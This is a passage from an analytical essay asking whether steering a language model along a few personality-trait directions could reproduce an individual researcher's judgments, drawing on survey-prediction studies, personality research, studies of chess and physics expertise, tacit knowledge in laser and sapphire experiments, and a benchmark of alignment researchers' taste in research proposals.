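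No real predictor is likely to reach the 61.2 per cent ceiling. Even a person's own earlier answers contain noise, so they recover only 58 per cent of the person-by-item signal. On the measure of individual fidelity, those answers would score about 37 per cent (the square of 0.612, the correlation between the two rounds), whereas the model scored 5.28 per cent. The 37 per cent is a fairer target for a copy of a person, since it is roughly how well we could predict her answers from the ones she gave a month earlier.

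### What richer descriptions added

The model may have known too little about each person. Ahn and colleagues tested this on a second dataset, the Megastudy, in which 1,728 people from the same pool answered 133 new questions. GPT-4.1 made its predictions from four descriptions of increasing length. The last two columns give the recovered signal in percentage points of the variance in deviations.

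| What the model received | Individual fidelity (%) | Person signal recovered | Person-by-item signal recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Demographics | 2.19 | 0.00 | 3.11 |
| Psychological summary | 2.50 | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Full record of earlier surveys | 4.44 | 1.55 | 4.31 |

The psychological summary is the closest of these to a trait profile. It helped the model somewhat in predicting who tends to give high ratings, but it predicted particular answers no better than the person's demographics did. The full record, about four times as long, did better but still recovered only about 9 per cent of the person-by-item signal, if answers in the Megastudy are as stable as those in the main survey. Telling the model to reason step by step didn't help when it had the full record and answered at the same setting, and neither did switching to GPT-5, DeepSeek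 or Gemini. All of these models now have stronger successors, which may do better, but the figures for how people differ from one another don't depend on the model.

The content of the description seems to matter more than its length. In the main survey, ten questions asked whether people supported certain policies, and the model recovered 13.4 out of 55.7 points of person-by-item signal. On 29 questions outside the policy task, mostly from psychological experiments, it recovered 0.4 out of 49.7 points. Both groups of questions had plenty of stable signal. Presumably the description contained clues to people's politics and very little relevant to the experiments, though the model may also have failed to use relevant clues.

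Fine-tuning, which several proposals for imitating researchers rely on, weakened the models' recovery of the person-by-item signal. Training GPT-4.1 on participants' answers to earlier surveys lowered its recovery in the Megastudy from 4.31 to 1.71 points, and fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini lowered its recovery in the main survey from 5.67 to 0.52 points. Fine-tuning also raised the spread of GPT-4.1's answers from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread. Its simulated people therefore disagreed with one another about as much as real people do, but the model often assigned the differing answers to the wrong people.

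In a third dataset, of social science experiments, a fine-tuned model had an individual fidelity of 7.57 per cent on the experiments it was trained on and 0.73 per cent on new ones. But all of these models were trained on data from many people, so the results don't show that training a model on a large amount of one person's writing would fail.

### The person signal is not the same as personality

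General tendency accounts for only 6.4 per cent of the variance, against 54.8 for particular questions, but this doesn't rule out traits. The person signal is only a tendency to give higher or lower ratings across the board, whereas most traits raise some ratings and lower others. An extravert, for example, rates parties higher and evenings alone lower.

A single trait, with one score per person, can produce every person-by-item number in the example. Ada and Cleo could each have an extraversion score of 1, and Ben a score of −2. Each question would have a loading, which is how strongly the trait affects the answer and in which direction. The loadings would be 10 for the party, 0 for the museum and −10 for the evening alone. Each person-by-item number is the person's score times the question's loading. For Ben, this gives −20 for the party and 20 for the evening alone, and the other seven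 numbers work out in the same way.

The ratio of 54.8 to 6.4 also depends partly on how the survey words its questions. If it had asked how much people would *dislike* an evening alone, everybody's deviations on that question would have changed sign, and Ben's average deviation would have gone from 0 to about −13. Much of his introversion would then have counted as person signal, even though nothing about him had changed.

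A trait-by-question model makes this precise. With k traits, a person's deviation on a question is

t₁l₁ + t₂l₂ + … + tₖlₖ + u + e

Each person has scores t₁ to tₖ that are the same for every question, and each question has loadings l₁ to lₖ that are the same for every person. The remainder u is a stable effect specific to this person on this question, and e is noise. The person signal is the special case with one trait that has the same loading on every question.

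Steering has the same form. When we add small multiples of k directions, each multiplier acts as a trait score, and the terms J(x)v₁ to J(x)vₖ act as loadings because they depend only on the model and the problem. So a steered model could reproduce much of a person's person-by-item signal if the remainder u is small with a modest number of traits and the model's loadings match how those traits affect real people's answers.

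Ahn and colleagues ran one analysis that bears on both conditions. For each question, they predicted a person's deviation using the same earlier records that the language model's descriptions came from. They used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that can handle many predictors without fitting too much noise. In effect, the records served as trait scores, and the regression estimated the loadings from other participants' answers to the question.

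The regression reached an individual fidelity of 15.35 per cent in the main survey, about a quarter of the stable share. The person signal is only 6.4 per cent, so at least about 9 points must have come from the person-by-item signal. General information about people predicts some of their particular answers, and a simple linear model extracted nearly three times as much of it as GPT-4.1-mini did.

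This comparison isn't quite fair, because the language model was not given other people's answers to the question. But it suggests that the records contained useful information about people that the model failed to connect to the questions. A steered model would need to make the same connection, and if nobody has considered a research problem yet, there are no answers from other people to learn the loadings from.

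The regression also had far more than five traits as inputs. *Twin-2K-500* lists scores for the Big Five and more than a dozen other characteristics, including empathy, need for cognition (how much someone enjoys thinking) and attitudes to spending. The regression could use the numerical answers to the personality measures, as well as cognitive tests, economic preferences and demographics. Three quarters of the stable variance still remained unexplained, and five scores alone would presumably have left more.

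### How many tendencies lie behind the answers

With as many traits as questions, the formula can fit any set of answers, because each question can have its own trait. The compression claim therefore depends on how quickly the remainder u shrinks as we add traits, which the analysis of the 49 questions didn't measure. Repeated answers make this measurable in principle. If two questions share a trait, a person's answer to one in the first round helps predict her answer to the other in the second, whereas noise doesn't carry over between rounds.

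*Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) had already fitted a model of this kind to political opinions. It used a survey that asked Americans for their views on 13 policies in January 2014 and again in late February. Of the 1,137 people in the first round, 513 also answered the second. The trait is ideology, a position on a scale that the model estimates from the correlations between people's opinions.

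| Source of variation in opinions | One dimension of ideology (%) | Two dimensions of ideology (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 14 | 24 |
| Stable views that ideology doesn't predict | 42 | about 31 |
| Change between the two rounds | 45 | 45 |

One dimension accounts for a quarter of the stable variation in the 13 political opinions, and two account for more than two fifths. If the opinions were unrelated and equally variable, two dimensions could account for only about 15 per cent (2/13). Two dimensions therefore capture a meaningful share of political opinion.

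A single ideological scale still leaves more than half of the stable variation unexplained. People's views on immigration and marijuana were among the most stable in the survey, but their positions on the scale hardly helped to predict those views. Ideology best explained views on Medicare. *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, a 2026 book based on repeated surveys in Britain, likewise finds that many voters hold lasting opinions in combinations that no ideology would predict.

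A third or fourth dimension would presumably explain more. But with only 13 questions, each added dimension brings the description closer to a list of the person's answers.

### Broad and narrow traits

Personality psychologists have a similar dispute about how much the Big Five leave out. They arrange traits in levels, and the Big Five, called domains, are the broadest. Each domain contains several facets, such as trust within agreeableness. Facets divide further into nuances, the narrowest tendencies that a questionnaire can measure reliably. A single item often represents one nuance.

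In one common questionnaire, the items for trust include finding fault with others and being suspicious of their intentions. *The finer details?* (Stewart, Mõttus and colleagues, 2022) treats these as two different nuances. The researcher who criticised the plan for a lie detector may tend to find fault without being suspicious of anyone, and a single trust score wouldn't show that difference.

To find out whether such differences matter, Stewart and colleagues used 6,126 people's answers to personality questions to predict 53 facts they reported about their lives. They fitted models on one part of the sample and tested them on another, so a model with more predictors had no automatic advantage. *Leveraging a more nuanced view of personality* (2022) made the same comparison for ten outcomes.

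| Predictors | 53 outcomes, average variance explained (%) | 10 outcomes, median variance explained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five domains | 16.6 | 4.2 |
| Facets | 18.0 | 5.9 |
| Single items | 20.9 | 9.7 |

Single items predicted best in both studies. When Stewart and colleagues removed from each item what it shared with the domains and facets, the items predicted just as well. They concluded that much of the useful information was in the narrow tendencies that the items measure.

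The first column of results can also support the compression claim, because just five domain scores captured about four fifths of what the entire questionnaire could predict. In the second column, they captured less than half. In both columns, the questionnaire did not predict about 80 per cent or more of the variation in people's lives, though nobody would expect personality to determine all of it.

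Both comparisons probably understate what narrow traits can do, because psychologists chose the questionnaire items to measure broad traits. On the other hand, people in the larger study reported both their personality and their outcomes, so those who tend to agree with every statement would create a link between the two that doesn't reflect their lives.

The part of a questionnaire item that broad traits don't explain appears to include a lasting component as well as noise, much like the stable remainder u in the trait-by-question model. In *Nuanced HEXACO*, Henry, Baker and colleagues (2024) used data from 10,958 people in six countries and a questionnaire based on six domains instead of five. They removed everything an item shared with the facets and domains, and examined the remainder. Its typical correlation with itself two years later was 0.39, or 0.94 after correcting for the unreliability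 of single items. Ratings by friends or relatives agreed with it only slightly, at 0.10, or 0.25 with the correction. Twin comparisons also suggested that it was partly heritable. The lasting component is small and hard to measure in any one item.

The number of nuances is still an open question. Stewart and colleagues think it plausible that 100 to 200 would make a useful sample, and *The 100 Nuances of Personality*, an attempt to list them without duplicates, ended with 198. This is close to Branwen's hypothetical "Small Hundred". At five distinguishable levels each, 198 nuances take about 460 bits, so such a description would still be tiny for a language model. But it would need many more directions than the handful in the compression claim, and interference between directions was already a problem with five.

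Other work finds fewer dimensions. *Machine‐Learning Decomposition Identifies a Big Two Structure in Human Personality* reduces Big Five questionnaires to two broad factors, but notes that the result may not hold beyond those questionnaires and that individual items differ in meaningful ways. *The generalized lower triangular process prior* (2026) estimates the number of dimensions from the data and finds strong support for five in a 50-item questionnaire. This is expected, because the questionnaire had ten items for each of five domains. As with the lists of roles used to map persona space, the number of dimensions depends heavily on what researchers put into the sample.

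### Why traits seem to explain more than they do

Traits describe people's averages much better than their individual judgments. Suppose each of 20 ratings has a variance of 100. A trait accounts for 10 of that, always in the same direction, and the other 90 is unrelated from one rating to the next. If we average each person's 20 ratings, the trait still contributes 10, but the rest shrinks to 90/20, or 4.5. The trait now accounts for 10/14.5, or 69 per cent, of the variance in the averages, compared with 10 per cent in a single rating.

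This may be why the compression claim seems plausible to people who know a researcher well. Over many conversations they have learned that she is harsher than her colleagues, but knowing this may barely help them predict her verdict on the next plan. A model steered to be equally harsh on average could seem just like her over a long conversation and still have low individual fidelity. The proposals to imitate named researchers depend on predicting their verdicts on particular plans, so the low figure for single judgments is the relevant one.

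### From survey answers to research judgments

All of these figures come from members of the public answering questionnaires. They might be higher or lower for researchers judging problems in their own field.

Experts' judgments could vary along fewer dimensions than other people's. Lauderdale and colleagues also analysed a survey of state legislators and found that a single ideological dimension accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in their opinions, compared with 15 per cent for ordinary citizens on the same issues. Among citizens, the figure was 23 per cent for those who knew more about politics and 12 per cent for those who knew less. People who think about a subject for a living may well have more closely connected opinions about it. If alignment researchers are like legislators, a few numbers might describe their judgments quite well.

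Legislators, though, belong to parties, which give them strong reasons to hold a standard set of opinions. Research fields have schools of thought, but a researcher can usually disagree with hers on one question without losing her job. The best single dimension also differed between groups. Opinions on guns and unions best predicted other opinions among less knowledgeable citizens but were among the worst predictors for knowledgeable ones. A direction derived from the general public or from fictional characters might therefore be the wrong one for experts, even if a good one for them exists.

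Specialised knowledge probably makes general tendency a smaller part of a researcher's judgment. A researcher who doubts a result because they remember one control condition would doubt it again if asked again, but that doubt doesn't carry over to other questions.

The closest data on researchers are reviewers' scores from a 2014 machine-learning conference. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) estimated a variance of 0.24 for reviewers' general leniency or harshness and 1.27 for their deviations on particular papers. This resembles the pattern in the surveys, but no reviewer scored the same paper twice, so the 1.27 includes noise as well as lasting differences in judgment.

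## What expert judgment owes to knowledge and methods

Two equally harsh reviewers can still score a particular paper very differently, and one likely reason is that they know different things about its subject. Even an accurate list of their traits would miss that part of their judgment. Psychologists have studied what knowledge contributes mostly by comparing experts with beginners, while sociologists have followed laboratories that tried to repeat one another's work.

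### Chess masters and shuffled boards

The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found no large differences in how chess masters and weaker players reason, for instance in how far ahead they look. Masters examined about as many possibilities as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but they picked better moves to examine.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed chess positions to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild each position from memory. On middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were placed at random, playing strength no longer mattered, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

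So the master didn't have an unusually good memory for pieces on squares. Chase and Simon proposed that strong players remember chunks, familiar groups of pieces that they store and recall as a unit. They counted pieces a player placed less than two seconds apart as one chunk. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour, which are general patterns, not memories of particular games. In another test, the master recognised four of nine puzzle positions but recalled them hardly better than the other five (83 against 79 per cent).

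Later work corrected the result for random boards. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) found that the strongest players recalled more pieces than the weakest in 12 of 13 experiments. The exception was Chase and Simon's own. But the advantage was small. An extra 400 points on the Elo scale, which rates chess players, went with recalling about one more piece on random boards and five more on real ones. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) found a similar effect in other fields, including music and programming. The correlation between expertise and recall of random material was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for missing studies with weak results.

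The correction gives little support to the view that masters have better minds in general. A shuffled board still contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and someone who knows more patterns will notice more of them. Gobet and Simon's computer simulations, which had learned chunks from real games, showed the same small advantage.

By the usual estimate, a master has stored some 50,000 chunks. Ten trait settings couldn't specify them all, but a language model may already have learned them from its training text. The experiments also compared players of different strength. Two equally strong masters presumably share many of their chunks, so the differences between them could be much smaller. Recalling a position also isn't the same as judging it. A plausible explanation of de Groot's finding is that familiar patterns bring good moves to mind, but the memory experiments didn't test this.

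### How physicists read a problem

Physics problems come closer to research judgment, because people have to decide what kind of problem they are facing. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without solving them.

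Both groups made about the same number of piles, 8.4 and 8.6 on average. The undergraduates grouped problems that involved the same objects, such as blocks on inclined planes, while the PhD students grouped problems that called for the same physical law, even when the objects had nothing in common. In a follow-up with 20 new problems, one novice filed two under "conservation of energy" because they mentioned energy, although the solution depended on conservation of momentum. A physics professor sorted 19 of the 20 by the law that Chi and colleagues had intended.

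When graduate students and novices circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was, they chose largely the same ones, but they inferred different things from them. In one problem, a block fell onto a spring. A physicist saw a "before and after situation" in which no energy is lost, and this gave her a method. A novice thought of one formula for gravity and another for springs, and set them equal.

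The researcher who suspects that a lie detector is only picking up the topic of conversation may be doing much the same thing as the physicist. Her colleagues have read the same plan, but she recognises it as a type that has failed before.

Other researchers have struggled to repeat the sorting result. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012) write in *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* that most attempts fail and the failures don't get published. An earlier study with 94 students and 20 professors had separated the two groups only when the problems were specially built to contrast objects with laws. *Using the Biology Card Sorting Task to Measure Changes in Conceptual Expertise* also describes a purpose-built set of cards, which distinguishes biology faculty from students of other subjects.

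Wolf and colleagues had 18 professors and 23 students sort 50 physics problems. Most of the variation in how they sorted was between people the researchers called "stackers" and people they called "spreaders", a difference that was independent of how much physics a person knew.

This is a point in favour of traits, since stacking or spreading looks like a personal style that a single direction might capture. However, the experiment doesn't show whether the same people would stack or spread on another subject. A sorting style also isn't enough to solve the problems, because a stacker who knows no mechanics will still get them wrong.

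Wolf and colleagues also describe a study in which professors varied more in how they sorted quantum mechanics problems. Some of those who judged the results preferred another person's categories to their own. On harder material, then, expert knowledge may allow more than one reasonable reading of a problem, in which case the choice between them must depend on something else.

A little evidence suggests that a language model's manner can also change while its way of solving problems stays the same. In *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, Kortemeyer (2025) had GPT-5 Thinking sort 60 exam problems, and it grouped them by method of solution. He also had it solve a problem about a woman standing on a scale in a lift. When he told it to act like an undergraduate, its tone became more casual, but it still worked in symbols and checked its answer, whereas beginners tend to put numbers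 into formulas straight away. The trial was informal and used a prompt rather than a trait direction, and playing someone who knows less may be a special case.

### Copying a laser

A language model can learn chess patterns and the laws of mechanics from books, but some of what experts know isn't written down anywhere. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, called this tacit knowledge. He started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell", as *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* recounts. For example, most people can recognise a friend's face without being able to say how. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) applied the idea to science and held that no rules can account for how scientists find a good idea for starting an inquiry.

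The sociologist Harry Collins traced how such knowledge passed from one laboratory to another. In 1970 a Canadian laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at much higher pressure than earlier ones. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. They learned by visiting or telephoning a laboratory with a working laser, or by taking on somebody who had worked in one.

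Secrecy was part of the reason. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done the work, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Even a completely open laboratory would have left things out, though, because the builders didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossibly difficult. But a third laboratory's laser worked with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group's worked with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

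Elsewhere, a detail that looked trivial was essential. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a large capacitor that has to sit close to the laser's top electrode. The circuit diagram is correct but doesn't specify the length of the connecting lead, so anybody working from it would naturally put such a heavy object on the bench. The lead would then be too long, and the laser wouldn't work.

These were all trained physicists, but only some could build the laser. This case shows experts differing from one another because of particular things they had learned, unlike the comparisons between experts and novices. Their personalities may have differed too, but more persistent or more open physicists would still have needed to find out about the lead.

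### When patience is a kind of knowledge

In a later case, an observer could easily have mistaken such knowledge for a trait. Physicists in Moscow had reported for about 20 years that vibrations in sapphire die away extremely slowly, which matters for gravitational wave detectors. Laboratories elsewhere couldn't reproduce the measurement, and some doubted it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) followed a group in Glasgow that reproduced it in June 1999, after exchanging visits with the Moscow team.

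The Glasgow physicists said that the main thing they learned from their Russian visitor was patience. Before, they would have been tempted to accept a value if several runs in one morning had given it. The visitor would go on for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts. Collins describes this behavior, which could easily be called high conscientiousness, as knowledge of how difficult the measurement is. The visitor knew that a repeated low value usually meant that energy was leaking out of the apparatus, and that more adjustment could fix it. He cut corners elsewhere, spending half as long as the Glasgow group on pumping air out of the chamber, because he knew that the early runs didn't need a good vacuum.

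Other parts of the method were hard to put into words. The thread that held the crystal needed a thin film of grease, and too much or too little spoiled the result. The visitor sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose. A published account mentioned pork fat, but there is no vocabulary for exactly how much to use.

A model trained only on a researcher's papers is in a similar position to the laboratories that had only the articles. It can learn her conclusions and published arguments, but it will learn much less about her failed runs, the warning signs she has come to ignore, or how long she keeps trying before deciding that an effect isn't there. Adding a trait direction doesn't fill these gaps. Turning up persistence might make the model run more tests, but the visitor's persistence was useful because he knew which results to distrust.

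These two cases are limited evidence. The *Nature* editorial *A little knowledge* (2014) called the significance of tacit knowledge moot. Both of Collins's examples involve delicate equipment, whereas much AI research is done on computers, where code, logs and messages record many of the steps that papers leave out. A collection of one person's text as large as Branwen's could include such material. Collins also thinks papers could convey more than they do, for instance by reporting how many attempts a measurement took.

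In a later book, which Taber reviews, Collins argues that an important part of tacit knowledge is located in society, and that individuals draw on it. A model trained on a community's writing might pick up some of this shared knowledge, but that wouldn't distinguish the researcher from her colleagues.

### Personality and scientific achievement

Personality is still relevant to science. In *A Meta-Analysis of Personality in Scientific and Artistic Creativity*, Feist (1998) combined studies that compared more creative scientists with less creative ones. The more creative scientists tended to be more open to experience and more confident, dominant and ambitious.

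In *Openness to Experience and Intellect Differentially Predict Creative Achievement in the Arts and Sciences*, Kaufman, Quilty and colleagues (2016) later split openness into two parts, engagement with perception, fantasy and emotion, and engagement with abstract ideas. Across four samples totaling 1,035 people, engagement with abstract ideas predicted achievement in the sciences, while the other part predicted achievement in the arts. The link with science may be partly due to cognitive ability.

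General ability also seems to matter in chess. Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues (2017), in *Checking the academic selection argument*, combined the available studies and found that chess players outperform non-players on skills related to intelligence. Gobet and Simon, however, cited reviews in which players had no general cognitive advantage outside the game. The 2017 result suggests that chunks probably don't fully explain expertise, but general ability isn't a matter of manner or temperament either.

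Knowing that a trait is linked to achievement helps very little in predicting what a given scientist will conclude. Suppose that more creative scientists scored on average 0.4 standard deviations higher on openness than less creative ones, and that both groups' scores followed bell curves of the same width. If we picked one scientist from each group at random, the more creative one would have the higher openness score about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Even this comparison is between whole careers, over which a trait's effect has had decades to add up.

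Predicting a scientist's achievement is also different from predicting her position on a question. Openness may lead her to try more strange ideas, and so to succeed more often, without determining which of them she believes. Two equally open physicists can support rival theories. Some of the correlation between traits and achievement may come from the effect of success on personality, since success probably makes people more confident.

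Thinking dispositions come closer to judgment. Need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys thinking, affects how people respond to arguments. In *Effects of Need for Cognition on Message Evaluation, Recall, and Persuasion*, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris (1983) had students read strong or weak arguments for a university policy. The quality of the arguments made more difference to students with a high need for cognition.

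This looks like the toy model in which scepticism multiplied the flaws that the model had already detected. The disposition increased the effect of the arguments' quality only because the students could tell a good argument about university policy from a bad one. If the argument had been about the electrodes of a laser, the disposition would have had little effect, because most of the students couldn't have judged the argument's quality. A disposition can still lead to knowledge over time, since an enthusiastic thinker might look up the relevant physics.

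### Swapping traits and knowledge

A thought experiment can separate the effects of traits from those of knowledge and methods more cleanly than real cases do. Mira and Tess have identical scores on every trait. They are testing a lie detector that correctly classified 90 per cent of short conversations but only 55 per cent of a new batch. The new batch comes from a different supplier, and its conversations are much longer. Suppose there are only two possible explanations, that the supplier mislabelled many of the conversations or that the detector fails on long ones.

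Mira used to manage data labelling and has seen this supplier make such mistakes. Tess has built detectors and has watched several of them fail as conversations got longer. We can write each woman's judgment as

final odds = starting odds × weight of evidence

Mira and Tess have the same traits, so suppose both start with even odds between two explanations of the result, wrong labels and a failure on long text. Each then gives the result a weight, which is how many times more likely she thinks it would be if the labels were wrong than if there were a failure on long text. Based on their different experience, Mira gives it a weight of 4 and Tess gives it a weight of 1/4.

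| | Starting odds | Weight of evidence | Probability that the labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 1 to 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Tess | 1 to 1 | 1/4 | 20% |
| Mira, more suspicious | 1 to 3 | 4 | 57% |
| Mira, much more suspicious | 1 to 5 | 4 | 44% |

Mira and Tess have the same traits but reach opposite conclusions. Next, Mira will have someone check the labels, while Tess will cut the conversations short and rerun the detector.

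Now suppose Mira keeps her knowledge but becomes more cautious. If she used to report a conclusion once she was 75 per cent sure, she would have reported this one immediately. If she now needs to be 95 per cent sure, and each supporting check doubles the odds, she will want three more such checks first. She still favours the same explanation, but she needs more confidence and does more work before reporting it.

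A change in traits can also change the conclusion. Wrong labels are a convenient explanation, because they mean that nothing is wrong with the detector. If Mira were more suspicious of convenient explanations, she might start with odds of 1 to 3 that the labels were wrong. Her evidence, with a weight of 4, would raise those odds to 4 to 3, so she would still narrowly favour wrong labels. If she started at 1 to 5, she would end at 4 to 5 and think the labels were probably right. But if her evidence had a weight of 40, she would be 89 per cent sure that the labels were wrong, even with starting odds of 1 to 5.

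So temperament can settle a question when the evidence is nearly balanced, but not when the researcher's knowledge strongly favors one answer. This helps the compression claim somewhat, because unanswered research questions are often nearly balanced. Steering a model resembles altering Mira, since it changes traits while knowledge stays fixed, and it might well get some of a researcher's close calls right. But a question that looks balanced to the field may not look balanced to a researcher who has seen something her colleagues haven't. Tess doesn't consider the detector's failure a close call, and no change to Mira's temperament would give Mira Tess's reason for that view.

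Persistence can have larger effects over time. An impatient Mira might stop after the first check, while a patient one might keep going, find that the labels were fine, and change her mind. The trait would have changed her conclusion by changing what she learned. Over a career, such differences add up, so Mira's temperament would partly explain what she knows. But adding the same temperament to a model today wouldn't give it the results of the checks she ran ten years ago.

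## Whether research taste is shared, individual or reducible to knowledge

Mira and Tess disagreed about what a result meant. Researchers also disagree about what is worth doing next, and it is less clear what could settle those disagreements. When the researcher in the opening example said that even a working lie detector wouldn't be worth three months, she was using her research taste. Whether a few trait directions could capture that taste depends on what taste is.

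Research taste might be a shared standard, in that some projects are better than others and people with good taste recognise them more often. If the model has learned that standard, a single direction from worse to better judgment might be enough to capture taste. But a researcher's position along it would show only how often she is right.

Taste might instead be a stable individual preference. One researcher may like risky, novel projects and another modest ones that are certain to be completed, without either being mistaken. This view best fits the claim that a few trait directions can capture how a researcher thinks, because a person's taste could be a short list of weights on criteria that everybody uses.

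Or taste might be compressed knowledge of what tends to work. She has seen many detectors fail and many projects planned for three months take a year, and her judgment draws on those cases even if she can't recall them. This knowledge covers hundreds of techniques, so a few directions couldn't store it. At best, they could activate similar knowledge the model had already learned.

Research taste could be partly shared, partly individual and partly a matter of knowledge, but each would have a different effect on disagreement. If taste is a shared standard, disagreements are errors and should shrink when people read more carefully. If it is knowledge, they should shrink when people share what they know. If it is individual, they should remain even after people do both.

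### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected the most direct evidence on the taste of alignment researchers in *TASTE*. They recruited ten alignment researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for.

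Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that a full-time safety researcher might have proposed it. They also reported their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who hadn't heard her discussion. Guessing would give 50 per cent agreement. The table shows agreement on proposals written for the same question.

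| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion (%) | After discussion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56 | 46 |
| Medium | 49 | 42 |
| Strong | 59 | 68 |
| Any | 53 | 49 |

Before the discussions, experienced researchers agreed barely more often than chance. Agreement reached 68 per cent only for judgments they still held with strong confidence afterwards. Baig and colleagues credit the discussion and the confidence filter together, which seems right, since agreement across all confidence levels fell slightly after the discussions. The 68 per cent comes from only about 60 comparisons. Around half involved one researcher's strong-confidence judgments, for which agreement was 62 per cent.

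About 72 per cent of scores were 2 or 3, so many comparisons were between proposals that nobody thought very different in quality. When a strongly confident researcher's revised scores for two proposals differed by at least two points, agreement rose to 83 per cent for proposals on the same question and 79 per cent for proposals on different questions. So there seems to be a common standard for large differences in quality, but it is much weaker for small ones, which are presumably the cases where somebody would want a particular researcher's opinion.

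For the final benchmark, they kept only strong-confidence judgments made after the discussions with a gap of at least two points, and used each proposal in at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores agreed with the labels 77 per cent of the time. The best of 19 language models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and most of the others were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score could easily be off by ten percentage points.

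### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by main cause. They didn't connect the causes to views of taste, so the last column below is an interpretation.

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share (%) | View of taste it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17 | Common standard, applied with errors |
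| Both found the text confusing | 6 | Common standard, applied with errors |
| It was unclear how well the proposals answered the question | 5 | Common standard, applied with errors |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9 | Knowledge |
| They had different beliefs about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23 | Knowledge |
| They valued importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21 | Individual preference |
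| Other | 19 | – |

Misreadings and unclear text or instructions account for 28 per cent. These aren't differences in taste, and a copy of a researcher shouldn't reproduce her misreadings of proposals.

Differences in knowledge and belief account for 32 per cent of the disputes, and differences in what people value account for 21 per cent. One dispute over values concerned a proposal for a simple test of whether jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, leave detectable traces. One researcher liked it as a necessary first step, while the other thought it lacked novelty. They understood each other's views but kept their rankings.

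The line between belief and preference is not sharp. A researcher may doubt that a technique will generalise because she has watched it fail, or because she doubts most things, as the more suspicious Mira did. A direction might capture the second kind of doubt, since it is a general tendency. Assigning each disagreement one main cause is also a simplification, because people often have several reasons for disliking a proposal.

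### Telling stable taste from noise

The 53 per cent has two very different explanations. Suppose there is a common standard, and each researcher independently picks the better proposal with probability p. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.62, this gives 0.38 + 0.14, or about 53 per cent. Everyone would then apply the same standard, but rather unreliably. Or each researcher might have a perfectly stable taste that is almost unrelated to anyone else's.

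| Explanation | Agreement with a colleague (%) | Agreement with her own earlier judgment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Common standard, right 62% of the time | 53 | 53 |
| Stable individual tastes | 53 | 100 |

Only the last column separates the two, and filling it in requires independent repeat judgments, as in the surveys. The researchers scored the proposals twice, but the second time was after a discussion. They might have changed a score because a colleague persuaded them, or kept it because they remembered their first answer.

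If researchers shared a common standard and disagreed only because their scores were noisy, averaging two researchers' scores should have cancelled some of the noise and raised agreement with others. When Baig and colleagues averaged the original scores of discussion partners, agreement was 57 per cent, compared with 59 per cent without averaging. This is weak evidence against the noise explanation, and the averaged figure rests on only 44 comparisons.

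The filters also make it harder to study individual taste. Baig and colleagues justified them by showing that they raise agreement, which makes sense for a test of good judgment. But measuring agreement can't distinguish a mistake from a preference that one researcher holds firmly and nobody shares. Of the 92 pairs, the other researchers mostly sided with the label on 63 and against it on 16. Any individual taste left in the benchmark is probably concentrated in those 16 pairs, mixed with noise, and they are too few to learn much from.

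### Predicting one researcher's preferences

The main test did involve a kind of imitation, since the model was told to predict one specific researcher's taste rather than give its own. But it had no information about that person beyond the general background of the group. When the models were told to give their own judgment instead, Fable 5 stayed at 60 per cent, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51 to 62, and Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 52 to 46.

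A better test of imitation added examples of how the researchers had scored other proposals, with their comments. This had mixed effects.

| Model | Scoring guide only (%) | Scoring guide and examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 54 |
| Fable 5 | 60 | 59 |
| Opus 5 | 51 | 41 |

The models also had to explain their predictions. Those given examples often cited the techniques a particular researcher seemed to prefer. One model described a researcher as a conservative scorer who gave mostly 3s, marked down projects that relied on synthetic data, and saved 4s for concrete security measurements and a few favourite topics. Baig and colleagues regard this as overfitting, because they wanted models to reason about what makes a project valuable.

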